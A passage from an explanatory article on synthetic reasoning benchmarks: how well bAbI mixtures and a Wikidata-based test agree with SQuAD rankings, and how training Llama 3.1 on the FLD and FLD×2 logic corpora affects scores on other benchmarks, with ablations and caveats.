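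Tamari and colleagues later used the same method to measure the concurrence of their recombined bAbI stories with SQuAD. The table shows their figures beside some from the original study.

| Compared with SQuAD | τ |
|---|---|
| QAMR (questions about single sentences) | 0.94 |
| SQuAD with 20,000 of its 88,000 training questions | 0.94 |
| HotpotQA | 0.92 |
| NewsQA (questions about news articles) | 0.87 |
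| Dyna-bAbI, seven-task mixture | 0.78 |
| DROP | 0.77 |
| Dyna-bAbI, two-task mixture | 0.51 |
| Seven original bAbI tasks, tested separately | −0.35 to 0.03 |

The seven-task mixture falls just below the guideline of 0.8, and its Pearson correlation with SQuAD is 0.92. The mixture spreads out the networks' scores, which were nearly all perfect on the original tasks.

Some of this agreement comes from the difference between pre-trained approaches and the rest. On SQuAD, all ten pre-trained approaches beat all ten others, which accounts for 100 of the 190 pairs. A test that always put the pre-trained approaches ahead, but ordered the approaches within each group at random, would have a τ of about 100/190, or 0.53. The two-task mixture's τ of 0.51 is no better than that. To reach 0.78, the seven-task mixture must order about 69 of the other 90 pairs the same way as SQuAD, even if it gets all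 of those 100 pairs right.

#### A synthetic test that did agree

Generated data doesn't always have low concurrence. The researchers tried to build the simplest generated test that would rank approaches as SQuAD does. In their first attempt, a program picked 150 random words as a meaningless passage, chose one as the answer and copied the words around it as the question. It then replaced some of the question's words with related ones, dropped others and slightly shuffled the rest. This test ranked the approaches without pre-training much as SQuAD does, but pre-training gave no advantage on it, so overall agreement was low.

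The second attempt used Wikidata, a public database of facts, each consisting of a subject, a relation and an object. The program combined 50 facts into a passage, with lines such as "Mae Jemison profession astronaut" and "STS-47 orbits completed 126.0". To make a question, it took one fact, blanked out one part and reworded the other parts. One question is "human spaceflight orbits completed" followed by a blank. To answer "126.0", a network has to know that STS-47 was a human spaceflight. Although the passages are barely English, this test had high concurrence with SQuAD for both groups of approaches.

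Rewording was essential to the test. The database lists several names for most things, such as "Decatur" and "The River City", and the program chose between them at random. Without the alternative names, all the approaches scored almost perfectly and the test could no longer rank them.

The Wikidata test requires no chain of reasoning, while bAbI does. Concurrence with SQuAD is therefore little evidence of whether a benchmark measures reasoning. It mainly reflects whether the benchmark rewards the same skills as SQuAD, such as recognising that two phrases mean the same. A good test of long deductions might well have low concurrence with SQuAD because it measures something else. The original bAbI tasks are still flawed, because too many networks tied on them.

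The method also dates from a time when researchers trained each network separately on each benchmark. Researchers now usually test a language model on dozens of benchmarks without further training on any of them, so comparing the models' rankings evaluates finished systems rather than ways of building them.

### Whether training on synthetic logic helps elsewhere

Concurrence does not show whether learning a generated task makes a network better at other tasks. Researchers can test that more directly by training a model on generated problems and then giving it unrelated tests.

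Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic*, criticised earlier generators for using limited or arbitrary sets of deduction rules. Their generator, FLD (Formal Logic Deduction), uses a small set of basic rules from formal logic. Every other valid rule can be derived by chaining these together, so a model that can do this can in principle handle the rest. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, solved only about half of the problems. Training on FLD gave language models a more general deductive ability than training on earlier generated data, though it didn't improve every aspect of their reasoning.

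A year later, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, extended the generator and tried it on larger models. The new version, FLD×2, has about 50 deduction rules, a vocabulary of about 100,000 words and up to 20 distractors per problem. They trained Meta's Llama 3.1 models on 100,000 generated problems, a tiny amount compared with the models' original training data. They tested the models on 31 benchmarks, which did not include the generated datasets used for training. The table shows the results for the larger model, which has 70 billion parameters, after training on each of four datasets. PARARULE-Plus is another generated set of rule problems.

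| Accuracy (%) of Llama 3.1 70B | All 31 tests | Logic | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 60.0 | 57.4 | 60.0 | 46.2 |
| PARARULE-Plus | 60.4 | 57.7 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| RuleTaker | 62.7 | 61.4 | 62.1 | 50.8 |
| FLD | 64.2 | 65.7 | 63.6 | 52.0 |
| FLD×2 | 64.4 | 66.1 | 63.3 | 52.4 |

Training on FLD×2 raised the average score by 4.4 points. Scores on code improved even though the generated problems contain no code. Scores on tests that depend mainly on knowledge, such as science questions, rose by two points at most, which makes sense because the generated problems teach no facts.

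#### What made the difference

Morishita and colleagues also removed one feature of FLD×2 at a time and retrained the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model, which averaged 47.9% without extra training.

| Training data for Llama 3.1 8B | Average on all 31 tests (%) |
|---|---|
| Full FLD×2 | 52.0 |
| Vocabulary of only 100 words | 51.4 |
| One wording for each logical form | 51.3 |
| One-step proofs only | 51.1 |
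| Only two deduction rules | 50.7 |
| No distractors | 50.6 |

Removing the distractors lowered performance the most, though the differences are small. The distractors in FLD×2 are rules and facts that supply only part of what a proof needs. Without them, a model learns how to draw conclusions but doesn't learn when to avoid drawing them. In preliminary experiments, models often drew a conclusion even when one of its conditions was missing.

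In Morishita and colleagues' comparison, RuleTaker and PARARULE-Plus have the same vocabulary size, kind of distractor, number of rules and range of proof lengths. But RuleTaker raised the 70B model's average by 2.7 points and PARARULE-Plus raised it by only 0.4, so some other property of the data must matter too.

The gains are also harder to interpret because one of the nine logic tests is based on bAbI's deduction task, whose problems resemble the training data. The size of the improvement also depends on how the model answers. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the 70B model's score with three worked examples rose from 60.4% to 65.4% when it answered directly, but only from 82.1% to 83.6% when the examples included written reasoning. Part of what the training taught may therefore be something the model could already do when it wrote out its steps.

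The training can also do harm, because the generated problems are full of invented facts, and learning them can displace true ones. Morishita and colleagues prevented this by penalising the model during training for moving too far from its original weights. Models trained without the penalty did worse than models with no extra training.

Reinforcement learning on generated tasks has had similarly uneven effects. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a small model on tasks from their mathematics generators, and it improved on competition problems but hardly at all on school arithmetic.

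Such gains support a weaker version of the prerequisite argument, that generated logic problems exercise some ability that other tasks also need. But they are evidence about the problems as training material, not about what a score on them means.
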